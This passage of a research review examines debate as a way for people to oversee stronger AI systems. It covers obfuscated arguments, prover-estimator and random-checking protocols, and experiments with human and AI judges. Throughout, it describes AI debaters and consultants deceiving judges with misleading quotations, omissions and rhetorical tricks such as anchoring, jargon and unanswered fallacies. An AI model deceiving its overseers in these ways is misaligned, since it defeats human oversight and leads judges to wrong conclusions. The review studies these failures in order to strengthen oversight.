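Barnes and Christiano thought they could construct such arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. In a 2021 interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan, Barnes said they had not robustly shown this by experiment. They had written some of these arguments and judged from them that a practised debater could generally produce more. So it is unclear how often the tactic would defeat a capable opponent.

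### Why the judge cannot reject every such argument

A judge might rule against Alice whenever Bob says that her argument contains a flaw, even if he can't find it. But Bob could also say this about a true argument. Suppose Alice correctly claims that the 617-digit number is not prime. She reports the result of the test and gives a proof that the test is reliable. Bob replies that the proof contains a mistake, though he doesn't know where. Checking a random step would rarely help the judge tell this proof from the false argument about ranges, because the step would be right in the proof and almost certainly right in the false argument too.

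In this example, the judge could probably tell the two arguments apart. A mistake in a short proof is much easier to find than a factor of a huge number, so Bob's failure to find a mistake counts against him. Barnes and Christiano had more trouble with physics. Two of the honest arguments they began to write out reached about 30 claims each while less than half written, and an error in any one of many of these claims could have undermined the whole argument. The two sides barely disagreed on single claims. At most, one debater called a claim practically certain and the other put it at 96%. A judge often had to be at least 99% confident to favour the honest debater, which Barnes and Christiano thought was probably unreasonable.

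An honest debater cannot always avoid this by giving the real reason for a belief. Experts often rely on concepts and instincts built up from many examples. To convince a layperson, they have to replace these with a long series of small steps, which they may never have reasoned through themselves. If one of the steps were wrong, they might not notice.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that a judge can trust an argument only if it is small enough for a random search to find a flaw, or robust enough that the conclusion stands unless many steps are false. This greatly reduces the range of problems debate can settle in theory. For debaters with unlimited computing power, the rule about questioning copies had extended that range from PSPACE to NEXP, the problems whose solutions a program can check in exponential time. If the debaters are limited to polynomial time, the range shrinks to MA, roughly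 the problems for which one debater could write out a full proof for the judge to check.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* proposes letting Bob test whether Alice can do what she claims. Alice says she can tell whether a range contains a factor of a number. Bob multiplies two primes of his own and asks a fresh copy of Alice whether the product has a factor in a range that contains one of them. If the copy says no, Bob reveals the factor. This works only if Bob can make up problems that have hidden answers and that Alice cannot distinguish from the real one. For some problems, such as the "proof-of-work" puzzles that secure certain cryptocurrencies, it is hard to produce even one solved example. The post leaves open which problems allow the test.

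### Giving odds instead of finding the flaw

In *Prover-Estimator Debate*, Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) took a different approach. Bob no longer has to find the flaw. He only has to estimate how likely each subclaim is to be true, and Alice has to show that his estimates are wrong. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give the current rules in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. In outline, a debate goes like this:

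1. Alice, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. Bob, the estimator, states the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward that is larger on average the more Bob's estimate agrees with her answer.
2. Alice breaks her claim into subclaims, and Bob assigns probabilities to them.
3. Alice picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's estimate of it is too high or too low. She then breaks that subclaim down, and Bob assigns probabilities to the new pieces. If these imply a different probability for the subclaim from the one he gave before, Alice gains the difference if she predicted its direction and loses it if she did not.
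4. After a fixed number of rounds, a person judges the last subclaim, and the final payment depends on how far Bob's estimate was from that judgment.

Suppose Alice claims that the 617-digit number is prime, but exactly one of her 100 ranges contains a factor. Bob says that the number is certainly not prime and that each range has a 1% chance of containing the factor. These estimates are consistent. Alice now has to bet against one of them. If she bets that a particular range contains no factor, she will be right 99 times out of 100, but she wins only 0.01 points each time because Bob already thought this 99% likely. The one time she is wrong, she loses 0.99 points. On average she gains nothing unless she knows more than Bob about where the factor is.

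A dishonest Bob could use the same tactic against an honest Alice. Suppose her conclusion is true and depends on all 100 steps of her argument. Bob says that exactly one step is false and that he has no idea which, so he gives each step a 99% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the conclusion, but each of his estimates is off by only one percentage point, so Alice can win almost nothing by disputing any of them.

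The protocol therefore requires Alice's argument to be stable. Suppose that each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong, and that the errors may be related in any way. An argument has sensitivity ρ if, however small or large ε is,

probability that the conclusion changes ≤ ρ × ε.

If ρ is 4, Bob can be completely wrong about the conclusion only if he is at least 25 percentage points off on some subclaim, which Alice can pursue. The stakes rise by a factor of ρ with each round, so when Bob's later estimates or the final human judgment show that he lied, he loses more than he gained by lying.

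The theorem guarantees that if Alice is honest, has a stable argument and can answer every subclaim in it correctly, her average reward will be at least a known amount, however powerful Bob is. It also guarantees that if she often lies, Bob has a strategy that keeps her average reward below that amount, even if her argument is unstable. Developers could thus use her average reward to check whether training had worked. If Alice knows only a fragile argument for a true answer, she loses. Brown-Cohen and colleagues accept this because their protocol cannot distinguish true fragile arguments from false ones.

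Bob's guarantee has practical weaknesses. It holds on average over many questions, so Alice may still get away with a lie on some of them. The proof shows that a good strategy for Bob exists, but the procedure for constructing it uses the true answers, which nobody has. Training would have to find the strategy some other way. The bound on Bob's effort also includes a factor of 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims at each step, even though Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe his effort as comparable to Alice's. For ten subclaims, that factor is about a billion.

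The main theorem was originally wrong because it defined stability using the probability of each subclaim given the others. Lijie Chen, Jiawei Li and Zhiyang Xun found the error and fixed it by using each subclaim's overall probability instead.

### Objections to prover-estimator debate

In the comments on Brown-Cohen and Irving's announcement, Barnes praised the technical work but wrote that it should not much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, because a judge could always stay safe by ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated. She wanted a way to stay safe without also rejecting true arguments, and she did not think the protocol solved her original examples. The stability condition excludes any argument in which errors can accumulate, including proofs that need every step to be correct. Jacob Pfau replied that most people who knew of the problem had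 probably not seen it in these terms, so the result should matter to them.

Irving agreed with Barnes's assessment, and both wanted more experiments. Barnes thought obfuscated arguments might be rare in practice. They may be hard to construct for most questions, and the honest debaters in her experiments may have chosen poor tactics when they could have relied more on independent lines of evidence. Irving said later debate experiments had been too weak to detect the problem.

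A commenter, Gurkenglas, asked what happens if Alice knows where the flaw is and Bob does not. Irving answered that the proof assumes both debaters have the same knowledge and methods, as two copies of one model would. If Alice is a stronger or very different model, she may be able to steer the debate to places where Bob cannot defend himself. The protocol therefore needs closely matched debaters, as the original proposal did.

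Charlie Steiner described a judge with a consistent bias, such as one who finds any claim with a negative tone improbable. Because Alice writes the subclaims, she could word them so that the judge's answers contradict each other. Bob would then lose either for disagreeing with the judge or for being inconsistent. Irving called such biases a big issue because they can lead to a wrong answer even if people examine every branch of an argument.

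### Checking sources at random

In 2026, the three researchers who corrected the theorem published a simpler protocol with Brown-Cohen. Li and colleagues illustrate it with a debate about sources, in which Alice defends a statistical assumption from a social science study that an AI system carried out. The judge will accept the assumption if most published papers on the subject are correct and support it. Each subclaim is that one of these papers is correct and supports the assumption.

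Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice says that 66 of them support the assumption. If she is wrong that a majority support it, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 reports are false. Bob doesn't need to know which. If he picks one of the 66 papers at random and someone checks it, the chance of exposing a false report is slightly more than 1 in 4. Ten such checks would expose at least one about 94% of the time.

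If Alice says that exactly 50 papers support the assumption, one false report is enough to reverse the conclusion, and Bob can be sure of finding it only by having all 50 checked. The closer the vote, the less a random check achieves:

| Papers said to support the assumption | False reports needed to reverse the majority | Chance that one random check finds a false report | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
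| 66 of 99 | 17 | 26% | 3.9 |
| 60 of 99 | 11 | 18% | 5.5 |
| 55 of 99 | 6 | 11% | 9.2 |
| 50 of 99 | 1 | 2% | 50 |

In this example, the sensitivity is 1 divided by the chance that a random check succeeds. For other ways of combining subclaims, Bob gives each subclaim a weight. He makes the sum of the weights as small as possible while ensuring that any set of errors that would reverse the conclusion has a total weight of at least 1. That sum is the sensitivity, ρ. He then picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. Whenever Alice's conclusion is false, he has a chance of at least 1/ρ of picking a subclaim she answered wrongly. With 66 supporting papers, each has a weight of 1/17, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9.

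The rules set a maximum sensitivity in advance, and if Bob shows that Alice's argument exceeds it, she loses immediately. Li and colleagues consider this a natural restriction when an argument depends on imprecise human judgments, because people should distrust a conclusion that a single misjudgment could overturn. But under this rule, if exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the assumption, Alice cannot safely report the true count, and the debate cannot settle the question unless she has a more robust argument.

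A person may also find the chosen paper too difficult to judge. Alice then breaks the claim about it into further subclaims, and Bob picks again. After d rounds, a person judges the remaining claim. If Alice's first answer was false, Bob exposes her with a probability of at least 1/ρᵈ. If claims split into 99 subclaims at each of three levels, a complete check would cover 99³, or 970,299, final claims. With a sensitivity ρ of 4 at each level, a single debate has a chance of at least 1 in 4³, or 1 in 64, of exposing a lie, so about 190 repetitions would expose it with 95% probability.

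This saving requires every level to be as robust as the first. A majority vote across papers can tolerate a few bad ones, but the correctness of a single paper may depend on a chain of steps, and a claim that needs all 99 of its steps has a sensitivity of 99. The debaters and the judge must also agree beforehand on how to combine the subclaims. Someone who thinks one large trial should outweigh 20 small ones would not accept a majority vote, and random checks of the papers would not resolve that disagreement.

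The new protocol covers the same problems as prover-estimator debate, but its guarantees hold for each question instead of on average. Honesty is also the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does, whereas in prover-estimator debate Bob's winning strategy may depend on Alice's in complicated ways. Li and colleagues expect this to make training more stable. Bob also has less to do, because he only has to decide how much the conclusion depends on each subclaim, not whether the subclaim is true.

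### A limit on what any protocol can save

Li and colleagues also proved that no protocol can do substantially better if it treats human judgment as an oracle, or black box. To make the result as general as possible, they let an honest Bob and the judge work together, see Alice's whole argument at once and choose each question after hearing the answers to earlier ones. They also required the final claims to all be different and every step of the argument to have a sensitivity of at least ρ.

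Suppose Bob and the judge ask m questions. The proof shows that one can always change some of the human answers so that the right conclusion reverses but their chance of accepting Alice's answer shifts by at most m/ρᵈ. To be right 90% of the time both before and after the change, they must therefore ask at least 0.8 × ρᵈ questions. With three levels, that means 52 questions if the sensitivity is 4 and 100,000 if it is 50. In the vote of 50 out of 99, for example, the false report could be among any papers they skip, and everything they checked would look the same whether or not it was.

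These totals include Bob's predictions of what a person would say, so they limit the work of finding a flaw more than the human time. Doubly-efficient debate can settle even a fragile argument with one human judgment, but only if the debaters write out and search all 970,299 final claims.

A better protocol would need to use something that this model leaves out. Shamir's theorem uses the exact workings of a calculation, but Li and colleagues think it implausible that anyone could do the same with human judgment, because that would more or less require reading the program that produces the judgment. They see more hope in using Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice. Barnes has suggested looking for rules that reveal whether the debaters would notice a false step. For example, mathematicians would usually notice one in the short proof that a primality test works, but nobody would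 notice one among the ranges of a 617-digit number.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handling precise and imprecise claims differently. Debaters would have to prove mathematical subclaims in a formal language such as Lean, so that a program could check every step. They would use prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

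## Experiments with people: debates over a text with checked quotations

In the OpenAI physics debates, judges heard competing claims about ice and water and had no source to check them against. Later experimenters gave both debaters the same document and let them show the judge passages from it. Between 2022 and 2024, four studies tested whether this leads human judges to the right answer, and a fifth used AI judges on a wider range of questions.

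### A story the judge has not read

The four studies with people took their questions from QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long texts, mostly science-fiction stories of about 5,000 words. Each question has four possible answers, but the experimenters kept only the correct one and a wrong one that readers had found tempting. For the later studies, they chose questions that everyone with unlimited time had answered correctly and most people with 45 seconds had got wrong.

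Each debater has read the story and argues for a different answer. The judge either hasn't seen the story or can look at it only briefly. The debaters therefore know more than the judge but aren't necessarily cleverer, which imitates one way an AI system might surpass its supervisor. Because the stories are fiction, judges can't rely on general knowledge. In the 2023 experiments by Michael and colleagues, judges began 91% of debates giving each answer a probability between 45% and 55%. The experimenters know the correct answer, so they can count how often judges find it.

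### Arguments that did not help

For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) hired 14 experienced writers. Each argued for an assigned answer in at most 500 characters and picked one to three short passages, or snippets, to support it. The judges, 194 online workers, had 90 seconds per question and could also search the story. Clicking a snippet took them to its place in the text.

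The workers did best when they had the story and the snippets, and worst when they had only the story. Adding the arguments did not clearly help. In a follow-up survey, workers who said they read the snippets were more accurate than those who did not, but reading the arguments made no significant difference. A quarter of the workers said they mistrusted the arguments.

The writers had worked separately, so neither argument answered the other. Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) tested whether rebuttals would help in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions*. They paid professional writers to attack the existing arguments, picked the better half of 32 judges, and gave them up to five minutes for each judgment. With snippets but no arguments, these judges were right 74.8% of the time, wrong 17.1% of the time, and otherwise abstained. With arguments,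 they were right 72.8% of the time and wrong 20.4%, and with rebuttals too, 72.2% and 20.7%. None of these differences was statistically significant. When the scoring rewarded judges for abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, they were wrong about 13% of the time with or without arguments.

This is more likely to be because these judges could consult the story than because the writing was poor, since raters gave the arguments and rebuttals an average of more than 7 out of 10. Snippets saved the judges time by showing them where to look, but they could work out the conclusion from the story without an argument. Michael and colleagues suspect that judges who could skim the story paid little attention to the arguments. They also point out that writers have less reason to avoid false claims when they will not have to defend them in another round.

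### Two debaters against one adviser

Michael and colleagues therefore did not let the judge read the full story. Their 19 participants, 12 of them undergraduates from the New York University debate team, served as both debaters and judges. In each round, a debater could write up to 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story. The judge could ask questions, reported a probability for each answer after every round, and decided when to stop.

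Judges chose the right answer 84% of the time with human debaters, compared with 74% when a single human consultant argued for an assigned answer. Consultants arguing for the wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time. Michael and colleagues estimate from the debaters' ratings of the questions that someone who had read the story would score about 92.5%.

The difference of ten percentage points is only just statistically significant (p = 0.04). The researchers added the consultancy condition in June, four months after the debates had begun, so the mix of participants differed between the two conditions. After adjusting for differences between judges, the result was still barely significant (p = 0.049).

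Judges in debates also stopped sooner, after 2.7 rounds on average compared with 4.0 in consultancy, and saw less of the story, 3.5% compared with 5.8%. Michael and colleagues measured the information judges gained in bits. A judge who moves from 50% confidence in the right answer to certainty gains one bit. Judges gained 0.09 bits per round from human debates and 0.01 from human consultants.

Those averages include losses from confident mistakes, which the scoring penalized heavily. A judge's score was the base-2 logarithm of the probability given to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. A judge who answered 50-50 at the start and stopped would have scored −1. Judges averaged −0.89 in human debates and −1.24 with human consultants, so those with consultants would have scored higher on average by answering 50-50 at the start.

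The same experiment with GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, showed no benefit from having a second debater argue the other side. Judges were right 78% of the time in AI debates and 80% with AI consultants. GPT-4 was bad at deceiving judges, who were right 87% of the time when a consultant argued for the wrong answer but only 74% when it argued for the right one. It was also bad at finding evidence. In debates, it quoted about a third as much new text per round as people did, and 35% of what it quoted repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people.

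Michael and colleagues then looked for the causes of the judges' mistakes. In 52% of the mistaken verdicts in human consultancy, the judge had failed to get the key evidence out of a dishonest consultant. In human debate, the honest debater had not presented important evidence when it was needed in 46% of the mistaken verdicts. Debate judges also contributed to the mistakes by missing a clear argument from the honest debater in 38% of these verdicts and by stopping too early in a third, either after a single round or just after changing sides.

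### More persuasive debaters

Within a year, AI debaters had improved enough to change the result. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) used a newer model, GPT-4 Turbo, in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. For each turn, the model wrote 16 versions of its argument, and a second model picked the most persuasive. Debates lasted three rounds, with at most 150 words per debater per round. The researchers selected 21 human judges for agreement with one another and for well-written explanations. These judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% for judges who saw only the question and the two answers.

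| Source | Debaters or consultant | Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michael and colleagues | People | People | not tested | 74% | 84% |
| Michael and colleagues | GPT-4 | People | not tested | 80% | 78% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Khan and colleagues | GPT-4 Turbo | AI model | 48% | 54% | 76% |

The two studies used different questions, rules and judges, so small differences between their results mean little. But in the second, AI debate clearly beat AI consultancy for both kinds of judge. Letting human judges ask questions between rounds did not improve their accuracy. Pooling the verdicts of up to six people on the same question raised accuracy in debate to between 95% and 98%.

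Khan and colleagues also tested what happens as debaters get better at winning, which matters because training would reward winning. They ran a tournament between 20 AI debaters of different strengths and rated them like chess players. More persuasive debaters led the AI judge to more correct verdicts, because the debaters improved more when arguing for the right answer than for the wrong one. More persuasive consultants led to fewer correct verdicts. Human judges were less accurate when given two weaker debaters, which suggests that debater skill affects human judges too.

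One reason for caution is that the developers had already trained these models to be honest. Some conceded when assigned the wrong answer, despite instructions not to, and so revealed the right answer to the judge. Khan and colleagues repeatedly rewrote the instructions to reduce this, but did not claim that their results would hold for models inclined to deceive.

They also selected persuasive arguments rather than training the debaters to win. Later in 2024, *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* reported on models that had practised against copies of themselves. Judges again became more accurate as debaters became stronger. In one version, each side spoke once and neither could reply, the same format the judge saw with pairs of models trained as consultants. The models trained for debate still helped the judge more. So part of the benefit may come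 from what debaters learn to say by training against an opponent, rather than from the rebuttals.

### What a quotation check confirms

All of these results depend on the judge being able to trust quotations. In the experiments by Michael and colleagues, genuine excerpts appeared in yellow, and a side panel listed them in the order they occur in the story. Khan and colleagues asked AI debaters to mark each quotation. A program then removed the punctuation and capital letters from both the quotation and the story, and searched the story for that exact string of words. It labelled the quotation as verified if it found the string and as unverified if it didn't. It ignored unmarked quotations.

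The labels help only if the judge pays attention to them. Khan and colleagues found that, with their first instructions, AI judges believed unverified quotations as readily as verified ones. When they changed the labels in finished debates, the verdicts stayed the same. After they explained the system more forcefully, AI judges gave unverified quotations less weight.

A match shows that the words occur in the text in that order, but not who speaks them, whether the speaker means them, or what comes before and after. Suppose the county report in the library debate contains the sentence "We found no evidence that Sunday opening increased loans". If Alice quotes "Sunday opening increased loans", a program of this kind will mark the quotation as verified.

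A story called "The Cool War", from the 2023 experiments, shows how a genuine quotation can mislead even without such trimming. The question is why Pashkov, a Russian spy, sells small arms to two Cubans. According to the answer key, he wants to use the Cubans as scapegoats for his own plans. The wrong answer is that he wants them to cause trouble for the Americans. But when he meets the Cubans, Pashkov tells them, "We favor any disturbance close to the United States."

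One judge discussed this question with a consultant who argued for the wrong answer and relied on that line. Over 11 rounds, the judge asked for plot summaries, the opening and closing passages, and whatever evidence a dishonest debater would use to defend the other answer. The consultant mentioned that the police had arrested the Cubans and found weapons, but not that the Cubans said a fat little Russian had framed them. The judge suspected the consultant was hiding something but still chose the wrong answer, with 60% confidence.

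In a debate on the same question, one debater used the same line about the United States. The opponent quoted the Cubans' complaint, and later a passage in which Pashkov, having taken an invoice from them, leaves it in a stolen car. After three rounds, the judge was 99% sure of the right answer. The judge noted that nobody had disputed the evidence for a frame-up, which came later in the story than the opposing evidence. When two copies of GPT-4 debated the question, both quoted the line about the United States in every round. One called it a diversion that served Pashkov's plans, and the other took it at face value. The judge had to decide what the line meant, because the program could only verify that it appeared in the story.

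Quotations help even less with claims about what a text leaves out. In the second study by Parrish and colleagues, one question was about the purpose of an alien ship that had captured some humans. The writers defending the right and wrong answers both quoted the ship's remark that its masters would be displeased if the captives arrived damaged. The writer defending the wrong answer inferred that the masters were bounty hunters. The best reply is that the story never mentions bounty hunters, but no excerpt can prove that. The judge has to search the whole story or trust that the opposing writer would have quoted any mention.

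### Finding evidence or verifying reasoning

In "The Cool War", the judge did not have to follow a difficult argument, because the answer was fairly plain once both debaters had shown their evidence. A debate could help get the relevant passages in front of a judge without helping the judge work out whether a conclusion follows from them, or the reverse.

Several results from Khan and colleagues suggest that their debates helped mainly with finding evidence. AI judges became more accurate when they saw only the quotations and less accurate when they saw only the arguments. Extra rounds, in which debaters answer each other, did not help AI judges. Of the human judges who filled in a questionnaire, 81% said they relied mostly on quotations. In 67% of the debates that people judged wrongly, the honest debater had chosen quotations badly, while an invalid leap of logic by the judge contributed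 to only 2%.

The opponent may still help the judge in ways other than supplying passages. Michael and colleagues found that human debaters quoted slightly less per round than human consultants, yet the debaters' judges were more accurate. They suggest that a claim becomes more credible when an informed opponent fails to refute it, even if nobody quotes a passage to support it. Also, Khan and colleagues removed the arguments only for AI judges, so people might not do as well with quotations alone.

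Kenton and colleagues tested the difference more directly by including questions where the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Six of their nine question sets were of this kind, covering mathematics, logic, science, common misconceptions and images. In the other three, the debaters could read an article that the judge could not. AI models filled every role. The debaters were copies of Gemini 1.5 Pro, and most of the judges were weaker models.

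Debate beat consultancy in both groups. When the article was hidden, every judge but the weakest also did better with debate than when answering alone, which is a harder test. However, all the judges did even better when they just read the article. When nothing was hidden, debate's advantage over answering alone mostly disappeared. On the text questions, GPT-3.5 gained a little from debate, and Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant gain. The weakest judge did worse with debate than alone, as did Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself.

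Khan and colleagues had also found signs of this. When GPT-4 was used for both judge and debaters, with no hidden text, debate beat the judge's best unaided method on only one of ten question sets. GPT-4's debates on general-knowledge questions also did not help Claude 2, a weaker judge.

Kenton and colleagues read 12 debates about logic puzzles in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer. In 11 of them, the judge had made a logical error. The losing debater had often identified the flaw correctly, but the judge had failed to use this. Pointing to a faulty step is therefore not always enough to get the right verdict, even when the judge can see the step. The sample included only debates that the judge got wrong, so it does not show how often this happens.

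This matters for the theory, which assumes that a judge always recognises a broken step once an opponent points it out. That is easy when the debate is about a story hidden from the judge, because the opponent mainly supplies a passage that anyone can read. Logic puzzles test the assumption properly, and in some of these debates the judge didn't recognise a broken step that the opponent had pointed out. Kenton and colleagues suggest that their judges had been trained to answer questions rather than to assess debates, and that this might be fixable. The models in these studies are now far out of date, and researchers have continued to pair weak judges with stronger models, as in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026).

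Kenton and colleagues also found an advantage of debate that does not depend on hidden text. In one variation, the consultant argued for whichever answer it had picked as correct, and judges tended to agree with it even when that answer was wrong. When an opponent argued against the consultant's choice, judges rejected wrong answers much more often, but they also rejected more correct ones.

### From one story to many sources

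A debate about a closed story settles in advance three of the five things that Alice's judge has to check. The story exists, a program can compare every quotation with the experimenters' copy, and the story is reliable by definition, since the text itself determines how many rifles there are in "The Cool War". That leaves the debaters to argue over whether someone has left out contrary evidence and whether the conclusion follows. The experiments with people are strong evidence that an opponent helps with omissions when both sides have read everything, and weaker evidence that an opponent helps with reasoning.

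If Alice cites a county report, Bob may not have read the later report that contradicts it, or know that it exists, so his silence is only weak evidence that nothing contradicts her. In the story experiments, honest debaters had only 5,000 words to search, and even skilled debaters missed important passages. Khan and colleagues call it an open question whether their results would carry over to debates that draw on published literature. They expect useful debates to rest on trusted sources or data, but their program checks only the wording of a quotation, so somebody else would have to establish which sources deserve trust. That is a different kind of work, and the effort it takes depends on how people check sources in practice.

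The answer key also makes these experiments simpler than disputes about real reports, which may have no agreed answer. Judges in the 2023 study had to predict which answer the question writer had marked as correct, and debaters who knew the story rated about one question in ten as equally arguable either way. Judges also often come to real disputes with opinions of their own, a problem that fictional stories avoid and that *Confirmation bias* (2025) treats as a challenge for scalable oversight in general.

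## Experiments with people: prior beliefs and rhetorical tricks

The people who judged debates about science-fiction stories had no reason to favour either answer. But on most questions that matter, a judge already has an opinion, and a debater can choose words that appeal to it or distract from the evidence. Four studies from 2025 and 2026 examined how this affects human judges. Two found that debate moves people towards the truth. The other two found that people become surer of wrong answers while checking them, and that a debater can win votes through style.

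### Judges who already have an opinion

For *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) recruited judges who disagreed about COVID-19, picking 34 people with mainstream scientific views and 34 sceptics from 650 candidates. Each person judged several claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as that homemade cloth masks block aerosols less well than surgical ones. The judge first marked the claim as true or false and rated their confidence. Then either two copies of GPT-4o argued about the claim for three rounds, or one copy acted as a consultant. The models could cite reference sources, and the judge could ask questions. Afterwards the judge answered again.

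Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that most people know little about. For each, they found roughly equal numbers of people whose general belief about it was true and people whose belief was false. Someone who believed that supersonic aircraft never existed, for example, might conclude that US policy on them in the 1970s dealt only with exploratory research. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 then debated the specific point, each making three statements of at most 100 words.

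| Study | Judges | Condition | Right before | Right after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | Mainstream | Debate | 64.2% | 71.1% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Mainstream | Consultancy | 63.4% | 55.9% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Sceptical | Debate | 62.0% | 69.0% |
| Rahman and colleagues | Sceptical | Consultancy | 59.3% | 64.3% |
| Carro and colleagues | Mixed | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
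| Carro and colleagues | Mixed | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |

Debate about COVID-19 improved accuracy by about seven percentage points for both mainstream and sceptical judges. Mainstream judges were 15.2 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, because the consultant made them less accurate. When a mainstream judge began with the right answer and the consultant argued against it, the judge kept the right answer only 39.5% of the time. Sceptics were only 4.7 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.2).

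The two groups began with almost the same accuracy, so a person's general view of the pandemic was a poor guide to which specific claims they would get wrong. For example, someone who correctly trusts masks may still be wrong to reject the claim about cloth ones. Comparing judges by their confidence in a particular answer is a better way to test whether debate can overcome a belief. Among judges who started out wrong, debate corrected 61.5% of those with little confidence in their answer and 33.3% of those who were at least 70% confident.

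Rahman and colleagues also measured whether judges' confidence matched their accuracy. They used the Brier score, which averages the squared gap between each stated probability and the outcome, so lower is better. A judge who always answers 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debates, only slightly better than that, and 0.335 after consultancy, which is worse than answering 50% every time.

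The experiments by Carro and colleagues had 507 participants, but judging by the percentages, only about 90 were in the debate condition shown in the table. Their improvement is statistically significant (p = .028) because the same people answered twice. However, they started well below the consultancy group, and with so few people, their final accuracy of 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. Another group read a debate and then answered a related question it had not covered. After the debate about aircraft policy, for example, the question might be whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight. This group was right 58.4% of the time. Carro and colleagues take this as a sign that the correction spreads to related beliefs, but this result was also statistically indistinguishable from chance.

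### When a judge looks for evidence alone

A judge may also know which answer an AI system prefers and lean towards it because the system is usually right. For *Confirmation bias*, Gabriel Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each on contract law, the law of evidence, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability for each of two answers and then read GPT-4's answer, knowing that the model was "correct most of the time, but not all of the time". They then spent about 20 minutes per question checking the answer online.

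GPT-4 was right on 75% of the questions. After their research, participants were right on 73% to 74%, so they would have done slightly better by always agreeing with it. When GPT-4 was wrong, their research still made them more confident in its answer on average, though the increase was smaller than when it was right. Many took a failure to find contrary evidence as support for its answer. One wrote, "I saw no reasoning that pointed to Option B being the correct answer."

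In the library debate, such a judge might never find the later report showing that weekday loans fell, whereas Bob has a reason to look for it. But *Confirmation bias* did not test a full debate. In a smaller preliminary experiment, 192 people discussed questions with GPT-3.5, and half also saw one short argument for each answer. Those who saw the arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others and 75% for the model alone.

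Recchia and colleagues also reanalysed an influential 2022 experiment, *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, in which people chatting with an AI model did better than either the people or the model alone. On factual questions, participants sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended up with the right answer and 5.6 when they didn't, and they did best when they sent none. This suggests that people answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. This strategy works as long as people know some things the model does not, so it stops working as models improve.

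### Tricks in a detective debate

Liu and colleagues tested whether a debater can win votes through style. They took four detective stories with known solutions and had language models argue over two suspects, the culprit and the innocent person readers had most often blamed. Each side recounted some facts, made its accusation and then replied to the other. Neither side could invent evidence. The judges were 369 people who had not read the stories, and each judged one debate.

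Four of the 68 debates contained no tricks. In the other 64, the researchers had a model rewrite one side's accusation and rebuttal in one of four ways:

- **Anchoring.** People tend to give too much weight to what they hear first, so the debater keeps returning to the facts in its opening speech.
- **Overlooked fallacies.** The debater uses a faulty form of reasoning, for example by treating a single outburst as proof of someone's character.
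- **Jargon.** The debater describes ordinary facts in legal or forensic terms.
- **Length.** The debater argues at greater length and adds another supporting reason.

By design, the tricks helped true and false accusations equally often. On average, they moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (p = .002). The estimates for the four tricks ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant on its own, since fewer than 80 people judged debates with each trick.

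Those 8.6 points are half the difference in how often judges chose the first speaker in two sets of debates. They did so 66.9% of the time when the first speaker used a trick and 49.7% of the time when the second speaker did. When neither used one, the figure was 70.8%. In the raw figures, tricks helped second speakers but did not help first speakers, although only 72 people judged the debates without tricks.

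The result for length is also hard to interpret. In the researchers' example, the plain version mentions muddy footprints that connect a suspect to a garden. The long version adds that someone had broken the latch of the rear gate and that a witness saw the suspect near it. A judge may reasonably find the long version more convincing because it contains more evidence.

Two features of the design probably make the tricks look stronger than they would be in an ordinary debate. First, six AI models judged every debate before people did, and Liu and colleagues kept a manipulated debate only if the trick won over at least one model and put off none. Otherwise they generated a new version. Second, they left the opponent's speeches unchanged from the debate without tricks, so the opponent rebutted the original argument and could not point out a fallacy or explain the jargon. Debate relies on such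 replies, so the experiment measured the effect of tricks that go unanswered.

On the other hand, the models wrote these tricks to fit a written description. They were not trained to find what persuades people, and they did not tailor the tricks to individual judges. Debaters with that training, or that tailored their tricks, could be more persuasive, so 8.6 points is neither an upper nor a lower limit.

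The debates gave judges little help even without tricks. Based on the published figures, about 52% of all judges named the culprit, and the share was about the same among those who saw no trick. Liu and colleagues report that 63% of judges were right when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, compared with 41% when it spoke second. But each story had a fixed speaking order. The culprit's accuser spoke first in two stories and second in the other two, so the gap may exist only because the second pair was harder.

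### Why judges can learn from a debate and still fall for tricks

The good and bad results are compatible because the studies compared different things. Carro et al. and Rahman et al. compared people's answers before and after a debate, while Liu et al. compared debates in which different sides used the trick. A debate can move more judges towards the truth than away from it even if style determines some of the verdicts.

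Suppose honest debaters win 65% of debates when nobody uses tricks, but 56% when only the dishonest side uses one. If both sides use one, the effects may roughly cancel out, leaving the honest side near 65%. Training would reward either side for a trick that works, so the danger comes mainly from tricks that help more in defending a false answer than a true one. Either side can use jargon or write at length, but fallacies are more worrying because a debater with a sound argument has less need of them.

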